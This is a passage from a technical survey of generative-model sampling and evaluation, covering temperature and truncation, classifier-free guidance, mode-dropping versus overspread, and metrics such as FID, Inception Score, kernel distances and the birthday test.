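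In long texts, quality seems to fall as the sampler admits more tokens per step, whichever truncation rule it uses. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) tested 22 sampler settings at a range of temperatures on eight language models, each generating texts of 8,000 tokens. The rank correlation between the number of tokens admitted per step and judged quality was −0.77.

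The order of temperature and truncation also affects the result. Software for running language models usually applies temperature first, so a high temperature flattens the distribution and truncation then keeps more tokens. In the overspread example, nucleus sampling with a share of 0.8 keeps A, B and C at T = 1. At T = 2 their probabilities add up to only 0.71, so nucleus sampling also keeps E. Choosing the candidates at T = 1 and applying the temperature afterwards avoids this.

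### The truncation trick in GANs

A GAN does not output probabilities, so its developers concentrate the noise that goes into the generator. StyleGAN first converts the noise into an internal code. Its truncation trick then moves every code towards the average code, keeping a fraction ψ of the distance, so ψ = 1 means no truncation.

*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) reports fidelity and coverage scores for StyleGAN's bedroom images at three values of ψ. Lowering ψ from 1.0 to 0.7 raised both scores. Lowering it to 0.5 raised fidelity further but reduced coverage. Scores for single images showed that moderate truncation filled in dense regions of the data that the model had barely reached, while strong truncation left many real images with no generated image nearby. Three settings of one model are too few to locate the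 best value, but they show that concentrating a model need not reduce its coverage at first. Similarly, removing only E from the overspread model in the five-cell example would raise all four real cells to their correct values.

### Guidance in diffusion models

Diffusion models usually rely on classifier-free guidance, which works with a condition c, such as a class label or a text prompt. At each noise level t, the network estimates the score ∇ log q_t(x|c), the direction in which the density of noisy images matching c rises fastest. Developers also train it to estimate ∇ log q_t(x), the same quantity without the condition. The sampler then follows a combination of the two, which *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) writes in this form:

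guided score = w · ∇ log q_t(x|c) + (1 − w) · ∇ log q_t(x)

Setting w = 1 gives ordinary conditional sampling, while w > 1 moves the sampler away from what the model would generate without the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two scores is the gradient of log q_t(c|x), the log-probability that a classifier would assign to c given x. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) explains that an earlier method trained such a classifier separately. Here the classifier is implicit in the two scores. Some papers report s = w − 1 instead of w, so the same number can mean different guidance strengths.

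At any single noise level, the guided score is the gradient of the log of a "tilted" density proportional to q_t(x|c)^w · q_t(x)^(1−w). People therefore often compare w to an inverse temperature, as *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) does. The comparison would be exact for the tilted density if q(x) were the same for every image, in which case w = 2 would mean T = 0.5.

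But guidance does not sample from the tilted density of clean images. That would require the scores of the density obtained by tilting first and then adding noise. Guidance adds noise to the two densities first and then tilts, which gives a different result, as *What does guidance do?* (2024) notes.

The error can be large. Suppose some feature of an image follows N(0, 1) among images that match the prompt and N(0, 4) among all images, and let w = 3.

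- The tilted density is a Gaussian with variance 1/(3 − 2/4) = 0.4. After adding noise of variance s², its score is −x/(0.4 + s²).
- The guided score is −x · [3/(1 + s²) − 2/(4 + s²)].

With no noise, the correct and guided scores are both −2.5x. At s = 1 the correct score is −0.71x and the guided score is −1.1x, so the guided score pulls samples inwards about one and a half times as strongly. A deterministic sampler that follows the guided score from noise to image ends with a variance of 4^(1−w), which is 1/16 here. Its samples have a standard deviation of 0.25, compared with 0.63 for the tilted density and 1 for the conditional data. A sampler that adds fresh noise at each step gives yet another result.

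Guidance can also push samples outwards. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, solved a case in which the images matching the prompt form several clusters and the unconditional model is a single Gaussian. They chose a single Gaussian because unconditional models produce much worse images than conditional ones, which suggests that they capture the data more crudely. Their one-dimensional example uses the same two peaks as before, N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), with N(0, 1) as the unconditional model. Guidance moves the centres of the peaks out to ±3w and multiplies their variance by w. It also gives more weight to samples near a central point, where the sampler would end up if it started from all-zero noise.

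At w = 3, their formula puts half of the right-hand samples beyond 8.1, although almost none of the data lie beyond 6. Each mode still gets half of the samples, but most samples fall where there are almost no data. This is overspread by the definitions used here, even though guidance is usually described as mode-seeking. It is consistent with the exaggerated features and oversaturated colours that strong guidance often produces.

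Pfrommer and colleagues also tested the inward pull on FLUX-Klein-9B, a text-to-image model. They chose prompts whose images split almost evenly between two kinds without guidance, such as a subject facing left or right, and generated 512 images at each guidance strength. As guidance increased, the kind that the model produced from near-zero noise took a growing share, but neither mode disappeared even at high guidance.

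### What the densest images look like

At T = 0 a model returns only its most likely output. Caccia and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on news, which always wrote the same sentence about a company's share price at this setting. Its samples were varied and readable at T = 0.7, but their grammar broke down at T = 2.

Concentrating on high density gives stranger results for images. Samples from the grey-image Gaussian described earlier lie about 55σ from the centre. At T = 0.5 the distance shrinks to about 39σ, so every image becomes greyer, and at T = 0 only the plain grey image remains.

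Karczewski and colleagues produced their cartoons and blurred pictures by changing the sampler partway through. They ran an ordinary diffusion sampler down to a chosen noise level, then followed an equation that keeps the full score term, which moves the image towards higher density, but leaves out the random noise that normally accompanies it. This leads to the clean image with the highest density given the noisy one, exactly if the data are Gaussian and approximately for real images. Switching at a high noise level gave blank images, at a moderate level cartoon-like drawings, and at a low level blurry pictures.

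Karczewski and colleagues also compared density with the size of the compressed image file, a rough measure of how much detail an image contains. For photographs of faces, the correlation between density and lack of detail was 97 percent. They had blurred many of the 1,344 images to different degrees, which probably strengthened the correlation. Earlier work had argued that guidance succeeds because it avoids low-density images. Karczewski and colleagues conclude that good image generation has to avoid the highest densities too.

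### Comparing whole curves

Sampling settings complicate any comparison between model families. If model 1 produces more realistic samples and model 2 more varied ones, the cause may be their training, or someone may have run model 1 at a lower temperature. The sharpened model and a perfect model differ at T = 1, but changing the temperature lets each produce every distribution the other can. The dropping model cannot produce D at any temperature. To separate the two cases, researchers have to vary the setting and compare the full range of fidelity and coverage that each model can reach.

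Caccia and colleagues made this argument about text GANs. At the time, many researchers thought that maximum likelihood training produced poor text because the network trained on real text but had to continue its own text when generating. GANs avoid this mismatch, and several papers had reported better samples from them, often without measuring diversity. One standard test used a fixed, randomly initialised network as the source of the "data", so that it could give the exact probability of every generated sequence. The score is the average negative log-probability, so lower is better:

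| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL, the best published GAN | 6.91 |
| Maximum likelihood, T = 1 | 9.40 |
| Maximum likelihood, T = 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, T = 0.001 | 4.58 |

Lowering the temperature was enough to beat every GAN on the test. The best score came from a setting at which a model repeats practically one sequence, so the test favored mode collapse.

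They then varied the temperature of each model and plotted quality against diversity. Models trained by maximum likelihood beat the GANs trained by reinforcement learning at every level of diversity, both on this task and on news text, although the GAN had received six times as many tuning trials. The diversity of the GANs dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. Much of their apparent gain in quality was therefore the kind that lowering the temperature gives without further training. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) later used the same kind of sweep for a new GAN. This GAN came considerably closer to maximum likelihood and did slightly better on one measure of overall similarity to real text.

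For images, the corresponding sweep varies guidance. In *Expanding the Quality-Coverage Frontier with Competitive Flow Matching*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared flow models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using the same 50-step sampler and varying the guidance of each. For SiT, a standard flow model, stronger guidance reduced a distance between generated and real images (lower is better) but steadily lowered Recall, a coverage metric.

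The paper's own method continues SiT's training with a random code as an extra input. For each noisy image, the network makes eight predictions with different codes, and training corrects only the closest one, so that different codes can come to represent different modes. At a Recall of about 67 percent, the distance fell from 19.22 to 5.91. The improved model also lost little or no Recall as guidance increased, so the loss of Recall under guidance depends on the model as well as on the setting.

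Unless methods are compared at matched guidance strength, a change in guidance can look like a better method. *Guidance Matters* (2026) tested eight proposed improvements to guidance on the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. It measured how far each one moved along the ordinary guidance direction, which gives an effective value of w. On 3,200 prompts, CFG++ won 61 percent of comparisons with ordinary guidance at w = 5.5, averaged over five automatic scorers. But its effective w was about 9, and against ordinary guidance at that strength it won only 53 percent. In matched comparisons, Z-Sampling still won 62 percent, and the other six methods won between 41 and 53 percent. Most of the scorers gave higher scores to strongly guided images, even when the guidance had visibly damaged them.

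*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) found that min-p did not consistently beat other text samplers on school mathematics problems once each sampler had the same amount of tuning.

The best guidance scale w depends on what is being measured. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) found that it ranged from 1 for Recall to 11.5 for a score of how well images match their prompts. The best scale also depends on how many images users draw per prompt. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) found that strong guidance usually helped when users drew few images, but often lost its advantage when they drew many.

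Some researchers reduce each curve to one number. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026), for example, sampled language models at temperatures from 0 to 2 and measured the area that each set of results dominates. A single number can hide the fact that two curves cross, with one model better for varied output and the other for polished output. The choice of model then depends on the use, and only the curves show where it changes.

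## Counting modes, duplicates and missing classes

Comparing models in this way requires measuring coverage from samples. The most direct method is to list the modes and check which ones the model produces. This suits artificial data, whose designers know the modes, but for photographs researchers first have to decide what to count as a mode.

### Mixtures with known centres

The simplest test data are points in the plane, drawn from several Gaussians with known centres. In *VEEGAN*, Srivastava, Russell and colleagues (2017) used 8 Gaussians in a ring and 25 in a grid. They drew 2,500 points from each trained GAN and called a point "high quality" if it lay within three standard deviations of the nearest centre, as 98.9 percent of the real points do. A mode counted as captured if at least one high-quality point was nearest to its centre.

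They reported both the number of captured modes and the share of high-quality points, because either measure alone can be misleading. On the ring, 99.3 percent of a plain GAN's points were high quality, but they all came from one mode. On the grid, a variant called Unrolled GAN scattered points so widely that some landed near almost every centre. It captured 23.6 of the 25 modes on average, but only 16 percent of its points were high quality.

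Counting a mode as captured when a single point lands near it is a lenient test. Each mode of the grid should receive about 100 of the 2,500 points, but a model that produces a mode at a hundredth of the correct rate still has a 63 percent chance of capturing it. *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* (2019) requires at least 0.01 · N/M points near a centre for N samples and M modes, which is one percent of the mode's fair share. For 2,500 samples and 25 modes this is also a single point, so the rule is stricter only for larger samples.

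The distance rule also fails in high dimensions. For 700-dimensional Gaussians, Srivastava and colleagues accepted points within ten standard deviations of a centre. But samples from such a Gaussian lie about √700, or 26, standard deviations from its centre, so a rule based on straight-line distance would reject nearly all real data.

In the five-cell example, a few hundred samples are enough to count the modes reliably. The dropping model captures three of the four real modes, and the sharpened and overspread models capture all four. The overspread model can be identified by its share of high-quality samples, which is 90 percent. Neither the mode count nor the share of high-quality samples distinguishes the sharpened model from a perfect one.

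### A thousand digit combinations

Stacked MNIST is a harder test built from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each image has a random digit in each of its red, green and blue channels, which gives 1,000 equally likely modes. A classifier identifies the mode of a generated image by reading the digit in each channel. *PacGAN* (2017), which trains the discriminator on several samples at once, uses 26,000 generated images, about 26 per mode, as Srivastava and colleagues did. Both papers report the number of modes found and the reverse KL between the model's distribution over modes and a uniform distribution.

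The last column of the table is 1000 · exp(−KL), the number of modes that would give the same KL if the model used them equally often.

| Model | Modes found | Reverse KL | Equivalent number of equally used modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN | 99 | 3.4 | 33 |
| ALI | 16 | 5.4 | 5 |
| Unrolled GAN | 48.7 | 4.32 | 13 |
| VEEGAN | 150 | 2.95 | 52 |
| DCGAN with PacGAN's method | 1,000 | 0.06 | 942 |

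Each early model spread its samples very unevenly across the modes it found. A perfect model would score about 0.02 rather than zero, because chance alone would make the split of 26,000 random samples slightly uneven.

The count soon stopped being useful for comparing models. *Bidirectional Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Gradient Estimation* (2020) followed the set-ups of both papers and found that every algorithm covered all the modes. Some of the earlier differences may therefore have come from implementation details. Srivastava and colleagues had already noted that a plain GAN can find all 25 modes of the grid with other settings.

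*HGAN* (2021) shows that a GAN can produce every mode and still cover them unevenly. It places three digits in different quadrants of one image, which again gives 1,000 modes. Several GANs produced all of them, but their KL ranged from 0.074 to 0.25. A model that produced half of the modes five times as often as the other half would have a KL of 0.24. It would still usually produce all 1,000, because even its rare modes would get about nine samples each.

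The classifier assigns every image to one of the 1,000 modes, even an image that shows no digits, so overspread can go unnoticed. It can also count a mode that the model never produces. Suppose the classifier misreads one digit in a hundred, with the errors spread evenly over the nine wrong answers. For any missing mode, 27 other modes differ from it in one digit, and each has about 26 images. On average, 0.78 of these images are misread as the missing mode, so it has a better than even chance of being counted.

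### The birthday test

Photographs have no list of modes to check against, but a model with few distinct outputs will produce duplicates. In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) used duplicates to estimate how many different images a GAN can produce. They had reason to expect few, because in theory a GAN whose discriminator has limited size can come close to the optimum of its training objective while producing a small set of images. A later version of the paper, *Do GANs learn the distribution?* by Arora, Risteski and Zhang, explains this result.

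The test has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of s images from the model.
2. Use an automatic measure of similarity to pick the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Look at those pairs and judge whether any of them are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches, to find the size s at which about half of the batches contain a duplicate.

The estimate uses the same calculation as the birthday problem. If a model has N equally likely outputs, the second image differs from the first with probability 1 − 1/N, the third differs from both with probability 1 − 2/N, and so on. The product of these factors is the probability that a sample of s images contains no duplicates. It is close to exp(−s²/(2N)), which equals one half when s = √(2 ln 2 · N), or about 1.18 · √N. This gives 23 people for 365 birthdays and 118 images for a model with 10,000 outputs. Solving for N gives about 0.72 · s², which Arora and Zhang round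 up to s².

They tested GANs trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. For DCGAN, batches of about 400 images contained a duplicate at least half of the time, so the researchers estimated that it could produce fewer than 160,000 distinct faces, less than the number in the training set. ALI, which also trains a network to map images back to noise, needed batches of about 1,000 images, which suggests a million distinct faces. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, the batch size needed to find duplicates that often varied by class, from 50 for cars and frogs to 500 for aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships. A batch size of 50 implies only about 1,800 distinct cars, although the dataset has 6,000. In both experiments, the duplicated images differed from their nearest training images, so memorization did not explain them.

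The estimates assume that all outputs are equally likely. In general, the chance of a duplicate depends on Σ q(x)², the probability that two samples match, and 1/Σ q(x)² acts as an effective number of outputs. Arora and Zhang give the example of a model that produces one image 10 percent of the time and otherwise draws from an enormous variety. A batch of 20 contains that image at least twice with probability 61 percent, so the test would estimate about 400 outputs, even though the model might have dropped no modes.

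They reply that this much concentration would itself be a failure. That is fair, but it is a different failure from missing modes, and it occurs in practice. When they ran the test on a GAN trained on bedroom images, 43 of 900 samples were corrupted images with the same noise pattern, and these formed the most similar pairs. Once they ignored those, even the most similar remaining pairs did not look alike.

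Unequal probabilities always make duplicates more likely, so the formula then underestimates the number of outputs. An imperfect similarity measure misses duplicates, which leads to an overestimate, so Arora and Zhang describe their figures as upper bounds. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) notes that the birthday theorem assumes uniform sampling, but Arora and Zhang maintain that the test works even for highly uneven distributions.

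In the five-cell example, the effective number of outputs is 3.3 for the data, 2.8 for the dropping model, 2.5 for the sharpened model and 4.0 for the overspread model. The sharpened model would produce duplicates most often, even though it produces every real mode and the dropping model does not. The test does not compare samples with real data, so it measures diversity rather than coverage.

### Bins, objects and classes in real images

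Three studies from 2018 and 2019 compared generated images with real ones, group by group. The models they ranked are now obsolete, but the studies' methods can be applied to newer models.

Richardson and Weiss (2018), in *On GANs and GMMs*, let an algorithm define the groups. They used k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide the training images into K bins, and assigned each generated image to the bin with the nearest centre. For each bin they compared the share P_p of real images with the share P_q of generated ones:

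z = (P_p − P_q) / √(P(1 − P)(1/N_p + 1/N_q))

Here P is the bin's share of the two sets combined, and N_p and N_q are the numbers of images in each set. A bin counts as different if z falls outside ±1.96, which should happen by chance in 5 percent of bins. The score is the fraction of bins that differ.

With 20,000 images per model and 100 bins, the fraction of differing bins on the celebrity faces was 0.12 for real test images, 0.21 for a plain mixture of Gaussians, 0.42 for WGAN-GP (a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty), 0.68 for DCGAN, 0.78 for a VAE and 0.94 for a GAN called BEGAN. The VAE's poor score is surprising because VAEs are trained to cover the data. It may be partly because the bins compare raw pixels. When Richardson and Weiss used a second network to add fine detail to the mixture's images while keeping their overall structure, the score rose from 0.21 to 0.34, so it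 depends on fine detail as well as on which modes the model produces.

The table applies the test to the five-cell example, with 1,000 real and 1,000 generated samples in exactly the expected proportions. Here a positive z means the model produces too many samples in that cell.

| Cell | Dropping model, z | Sharpened model, z |
|---|---|---|
| A | +2.0 | +6.0 |
| B | +1.6 | 0 |
| C | +1.2 | −4.0 |
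| D | −10.3 | −6.0 |

The sharpened model scores worse, with three differing bins to the dropping model's two, but the pattern of the bins distinguishes the two failures. The dropping model has one empty bin and small excesses elsewhere, while the sharpened model has too many samples in the largest bin and too few in the small ones. The overspread model may pass entirely, because the bins come from real images only. Each unrealistic image joins the nearest bin, and if these images happen to split 4:3:2:1, every share is correct.

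Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, instead compared the objects within scenes. They used a segmentation network to label each pixel with one of 336 kinds of object, then compared the area of each kind in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images. They summarized the differences in the means and covariances of these areas as a single distance, which for bedrooms was 428 for WGAN-GP, 85 for Progressive GAN and 23 for StyleGAN. The differences for individual objects were more informative, showing that a Progressive GAN trained on churches produced too few people, cars and fences, and one trained on bedrooms produced too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps.

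A shortage of pixels could mean that the generator leaves people out or that it draws them too badly for the network to recognize. To find out, Bau and colleagues took real photographs with people in them and searched for the closest image that the later layers of the generator could produce. The later layers can produce every image the whole generator can, so if they can't produce an image, neither can the generator. In the reconstructions, large human figures were missing rather than distorted. Such a search can miss an image that the generator could make, but this one recovered the GAN's own images almost perfectly. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) describes omission as a general tendency of GAN generators, but the reconstructions came only from Progressive GANs trained on churches and bedrooms.

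Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, replaced each ImageNet training photograph with a generated image of the same class, trained a classifier on the generated images, and tested it on real ones. If the generative model matched the data, this classifier should do about as well as one trained on photographs. The correct class was among the classifier's top five guesses 91.5 percent of the time after training on photographs, but 65.9 percent after training on images from BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN of the time. Two likelihood-based models did better than the GAN.

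The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images misclassified every balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener and spatula. BigGAN-deep receives the class as an input, so it cannot have dropped these four classes the way a digit model drops a combination. Its balloons may have been too uniform or may have looked wrong, and accuracy alone does not show which.

Changing the truncation isolates the effect of variety. In its version of the truncation trick, BigGAN-deep redraws noise values that fall outside a range, and a lower truncation value makes that range narrower. Top-five accuracy was 65.9 percent at a truncation value of 1.5, 63.0 percent at 1.0, 32.9 percent at 0.5 and 13.2 percent at 0.2. The score therefore falls steeply as a model becomes more mode-seeking.

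The classification accuracy score is much less sensitive to overspread. Ravuri and Vinyals point out that a model could mix real images with noise that resembles no real image, and a classifier trained on its samples could still be good. A model that memorized its training set would score as well as the real data.

### When the target density is known

In the sampling problems from physics and statistics described earlier, researchers know the target density p up to the constant Z. Writing γ(x) = Z · p(x) for the known part, they can average the log of the ratio γ/q in two ways:

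evidence lower bound (ELBO) = average over model samples of log(γ/q) = log Z − KL(q||p)

evidence upper bound (EUBO) = average over target samples of log(γ/q) = log Z + KL(p||q)

Bayesian statisticians call Z the evidence. A KL divergence is never negative, so the two bounds lie on either side of log Z and meet only when q = p.

*Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared twelve sampling methods and showed that the ELBO can be misleading. One target was an equal mixture of 40 Gaussians in 50 dimensions, with log Z = 0. The simplest method, a single Gaussian with independent coordinates, had an ELBO of −3.69, or −log 40, which is exactly what a perfect fit to one of the 40 modes would give. LDVI, a diffusion-based method that resisted mode collapse, had a far worse ELBO of −29.0. The EUBO ranked LDVI as the better method, with 51 against 164 for the single Gaussian.

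The EUBO can also be misleading. For diffusion-based samplers, q(x) is hard to compute, so researchers compute the ratio over the whole path from noise to sample, which can raise the EUBO but never lower it. On a target built from pictures of clothing, the single Gaussian had a lower EUBO than LDVI (939 versus 1,185), although the Gaussian had collapsed and LDVI had not.

Blessing and colleagues also propose entropic mode coverage, for targets whose modes are known. It assigns each sample to one of M modes and computes the entropy of the model's shares q_i:

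EMC = −Σ q_i · log_M q_i

The value is 0 if all samples fall in one mode and 1 if they divide equally among all of them. The printed formula averages the entropy of each sample's assignment, which would be zero for any model whose samples each clearly belong to one mode. The stated range requires the entropy of the overall share of samples in each mode instead. When the true modes are unequal, 1 is no longer the ideal value, and the paper suggests using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the sample shares and the true shares, with logarithms in base 2.

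For the five cells, with Z = 1, the EUBO is simply the forward KL given earlier, and the ELBO is minus the reverse KL. The two measures based on mode shares give:

| | Perfect model | Dropping model | Sharpened model | Overspread model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMC | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Jensen–Shannon, base 2 | 0 | 0.052 | 0.024 | 0 |

Both rows treat A to D as the modes and assume that the unrealistic samples split among them in the data's proportions. EMC is almost the same for the dropping and sharpened models, because entropy depends on how unequal the shares are, not on which modes they belong to. Only the EUBO clearly distinguishes the two models, because it is infinite for the dropping model.

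Computing the EUBO requires samples from the target, which the samplers are supposed to provide. Blessing and colleagues could calculate it for artificial targets. They had no such samples for the seven real problems in their benchmark and reported only the ELBO, which penalizes missing modes least.

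## Why one overall score cannot tell seeking from covering

Most papers on image generation compare sets of images instead of counting modes or computing densities. A pretrained network embeds a set of real images and a set of generated ones, and a formula computes one number from the two sets of embeddings. This number can show that q differs from p, but not whether q is too concentrated or too spread out.

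### The Inception Score

The first of these numbers to come into wide use, according to *M3-Score* (2026), was the Inception Score (IS). It relies on Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Let c(y|x) be the probability that the network gives to class y for image x, and c(y) the average of c(y|x) over all generated images. Then

IS = exp(average over generated images of KL(c(y|x) || c(y)))

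The Inception Score is high when the Inception network is sure about each image and the images spread evenly over the classes. The formula doesn't use real images, so a model that produced one clear picture per class, over and over, could reach the maximum of 1,000. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of only 232 for 50,000 real validation images. In the same paper, a generator trained directly on Inception-based scores reached 660, but its images had unnatural colours and obvious artifacts.

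### The Fréchet distance

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) does use real images. It takes 2,048 numbers per image from a late layer of Inception-v3, computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of each set, and measures the distance between two Gaussians with those means and covariances:

FID = ‖μ_p − μ_q‖² + tr(Σ_p + Σ_q − 2(Σ_p Σ_q)^(1/2))

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Researchers often replace Inception-v3 with DINOv2, a newer network trained on images without labels, and call the result FD-DINOv2. The formula stays the same.

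With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ_p − μ_q)² + (σ_p − σ_q)². Suppose the data follow N(0, 1) and two normal models are also centred on 0, one with standard deviation 0.5 and the other with 1.5. Both get a distance of exactly 0.25. Yet the narrow model almost never produces a value more than 2 from the centre, where 5 percent of the data lie, while the wide model puts 18 percent of its samples there. Comparing the two KL directions would separate the models. Forward KL is larger than reverse KL for the narrow model (0.81 against 0.32) and smaller for the wide one (0.13 against 0.22), but computing them requires densities.

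Any score that is zero at σ = 1 and rises continuously on both sides must give some narrow model and some wide model the same value, so a different formula would only change which models tie.

In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) found the tie in real image features. Chen scaled the features of 2,500 photographs about their mean by a factor c and compared them with the features of 2,500 other photographs. FID was nearly the same at c = 0.8 and c = 1.1, and slightly lower at c = 0.9 (19.43) than for the unaltered features (19.50).

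The formula explains that last result. If T is the total variance of each set and S is the trace of (Σ_p Σ_q)^(1/2), then FID is roughly T(1 + c²) − 2cS, which is lowest at c = S/T. With unlimited samples, S equals T. With only 2,500 samples, chance makes the two covariance matrices differ, so S drops below T and FID is lowest at a c below 1. Small samples therefore bias FID slightly towards models that are too narrow.

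### Different sets at distance zero

Two clearly different distributions can also have a Fréchet distance of zero, because the formula uses only their means and covariances. The wide Gaussian N(0, 10), fitted earlier to two peaks at −3 and 3, has the same mean and variance as the data, so its distance from the data is zero.

*The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example. The "real" set is the five corners of a regular pentagon on a circle of radius 1. The "generated" set is the corners of a second pentagon, rotated by 36 degrees and enlarged by a factor of √5/2, plus one point at the centre. The two sets share no points, but both have mean zero and covariance 5/8 times the identity matrix (with the usual n − 1 divisor), so the Fréchet distance between them is 0.

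Chen produced the same effect with images by optimizing 512 small pictures, starting from random noise, until their Inception mean and covariance matched ImageNet's. The pictures still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for 512 real held-out photographs.

### Kernel distances

Kernel distances drop the Gaussian assumption. A kernel k(x, y) measures how similar two embeddings are, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) combines three averages:

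MMD² = average k within the real set + average k within the generated set − 2 · average k between the sets

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) applies this to Inception features with a polynomial kernel of degree 3. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) computes CMMD with a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2s²)), with bandwidth s = 10, on embeddings from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Small samples inflate FID on average, but not KID or CMMD, because both have unbiased estimates.

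MMD's kernel determines which differences between distributions it can detect. Bischoff and colleagues explain MMD as a comparison of average features. If the only feature is x, MMD compares means, and adding x² brings in variances. KID's kernel includes products of up to three features, so its true value is zero for any two distributions whose averages of those products match. With a Gaussian kernel, which includes products of every order, MMD is zero only if the distributions are equal. Even then, a model that is too narrow can get the same score as one that is too wide. With bandwidth 1 and data from N(0, 1), zero-mean normal models with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.73 both get an MMD² of 0.061.

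The three averages show whether a model is too narrow or too wide before the formula combines them. Average similarity is 0.58 within the data, 0.82 within the narrow model, whose samples crowd together, and 0.38 within the wide model. Chen's own metric, ZID, keeps this comparison as a separate signed number. When Chen raised the guidance of DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model, the sign flipped, indicating that the samples had gone from too spread out to too concentrated.

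The overall ZID score is also more sensitive to narrowing than FID or KID. With 200 embedded images per set and one set shrunk by 5 percent, ZID detected the change in 97 percent of trials, FID in 8 percent and KID in 6 percent. But when Chen removed two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, FID detected the change slightly more often than ZID, 93 percent against 85. The sign describes only the overall spread, so a model that dropped one mode and scattered samples elsewhere might show no clear sign.

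### Classifier tests and transport distances

A classifier two-sample test trains a classifier to tell real items from generated ones and measures its accuracy on held-out items. An accuracy of 50 percent means the classifier did no better than chance, and 100 percent means it separated the two sets completely. Swapping the labels "real" and "generated" leaves the accuracy unchanged, so it cannot distinguish mode-seeking from mode-covering either.

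The result also depends on the classifier. In one of Bischoff and colleagues' tests, the best possible accuracy was 65 percent, but a network with too few samples or too few units stayed near 50 percent. High dimensions cause the opposite problem, because small differences in many dimensions add up and make the samples easy to tell apart. On images of the handwritten digit 1, the classifier reached 100 percent accuracy against both a single Gaussian and a mixture of 20 Gaussians, although the mixture's digits looked better.

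Wasserstein distances are also symmetric, because moving q's probability onto p takes as much work as the reverse. Computing them exactly is slow for large samples. The sliced version projects both sets of samples onto many random lines, finds the best pairing on each line by sorting the points, and averages the results.

The next table gives all these scores for the five cells, assuming that the classifiers recognise every cell and that the embedding represents each cell as a list of five numbers, with a 1 in the cell's position and 0 elsewhere. With this embedding, the cells are equally far apart and the common kernels all give a multiple of Σ(p − q)².

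| | Perfect model | Dropping model | Sharpened model | Overspread model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception Score (higher is better) | 3.60 | 2.89 | 2.94 | 4.38 |
| Fréchet distance | 0 | 0.135 | 0.052 | 0.127 |
| Kernel distance, Σ(p − q)² | 0 | 0.0136 | 0.0267 | 0.0130 |
| Wasserstein distance (cells 1 apart) | 0 | 0.100 | 0.133 | 0.100 |
| Best classifier accuracy | 50% | 55% | 56.7% | 55% |

The dropping and overspread models fail in opposite ways but get the same or nearly the same value in each of the four lower rows. The sharpened model is the best of the three by the Fréchet distance and the worst by the other three distances. The overspread model gets a higher Inception Score than the data because the unrealistic cell counts as an extra class. If the network instead spread its probabilities for the pictures in that cell, giving 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to A to D, the score would fall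 to 3.16.

Log-likelihood, the score that corresponds to forward KL, penalizes missed modes heavily but barely penalizes overspread in high dimensions. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) gives the example of mixing a good model with noise so that 99 percent of the samples are noise. This lowers the log-likelihood by at most log 100, or 4.61 nats, while the differences between models can be thousands of nats for images of 32 by 32 pixels.

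FID might still track one direction of KL more closely than the other for the models people actually train. Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, tested this with images sampled from an autoregressive model, whose probabilities they could compute exactly. They trained other models on these images and ranked them by each measure. FID's ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with forward KL's and 0.63 with reverse KL's, and KID's had 0.78 and 0.71. But the two KL rankings had a correlation of 0.89 with each other. All the models were trained by likelihood or a bound on it, so probably none was mode-seeking enough to make the two KL rankings differ much.

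### Real photographs as the generated set

Vashist and colleagues also treated random subsets of the ImageNet training set as a generator's output and computed each subset's FID against the full set of 1.2 million images.

| Images in the subset | FID | FID × thousands of images |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.13 | 41.3 |
| 30,000 | 1.37 | 41.1 |
| 50,000 | 0.85 | 42.5 |

They conclude that a model could score well on FID while memorizing images or overproducing common modes, because a low FID requires only a matching mean and covariance, which less than one percent of the data can supply. They are right about memorization. A program that replayed 50,000 stored training images would score 0.85, which is better than the 1.68 that Yang and colleagues measured for real validation images.

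The test is much weaker evidence about missing modes. A random 10,000 images include about ten from each class, in roughly the right proportions, so none of the subsets is missing anything large. The last column shows that FID falls almost exactly in inverse proportion to the number of images, as sampling error does. Nearly all of the 4.13 therefore comes from sample size, and FIDs from different numbers of images are not comparable. Betzalel and colleagues recommend FID∞, a version corrected for this effect.

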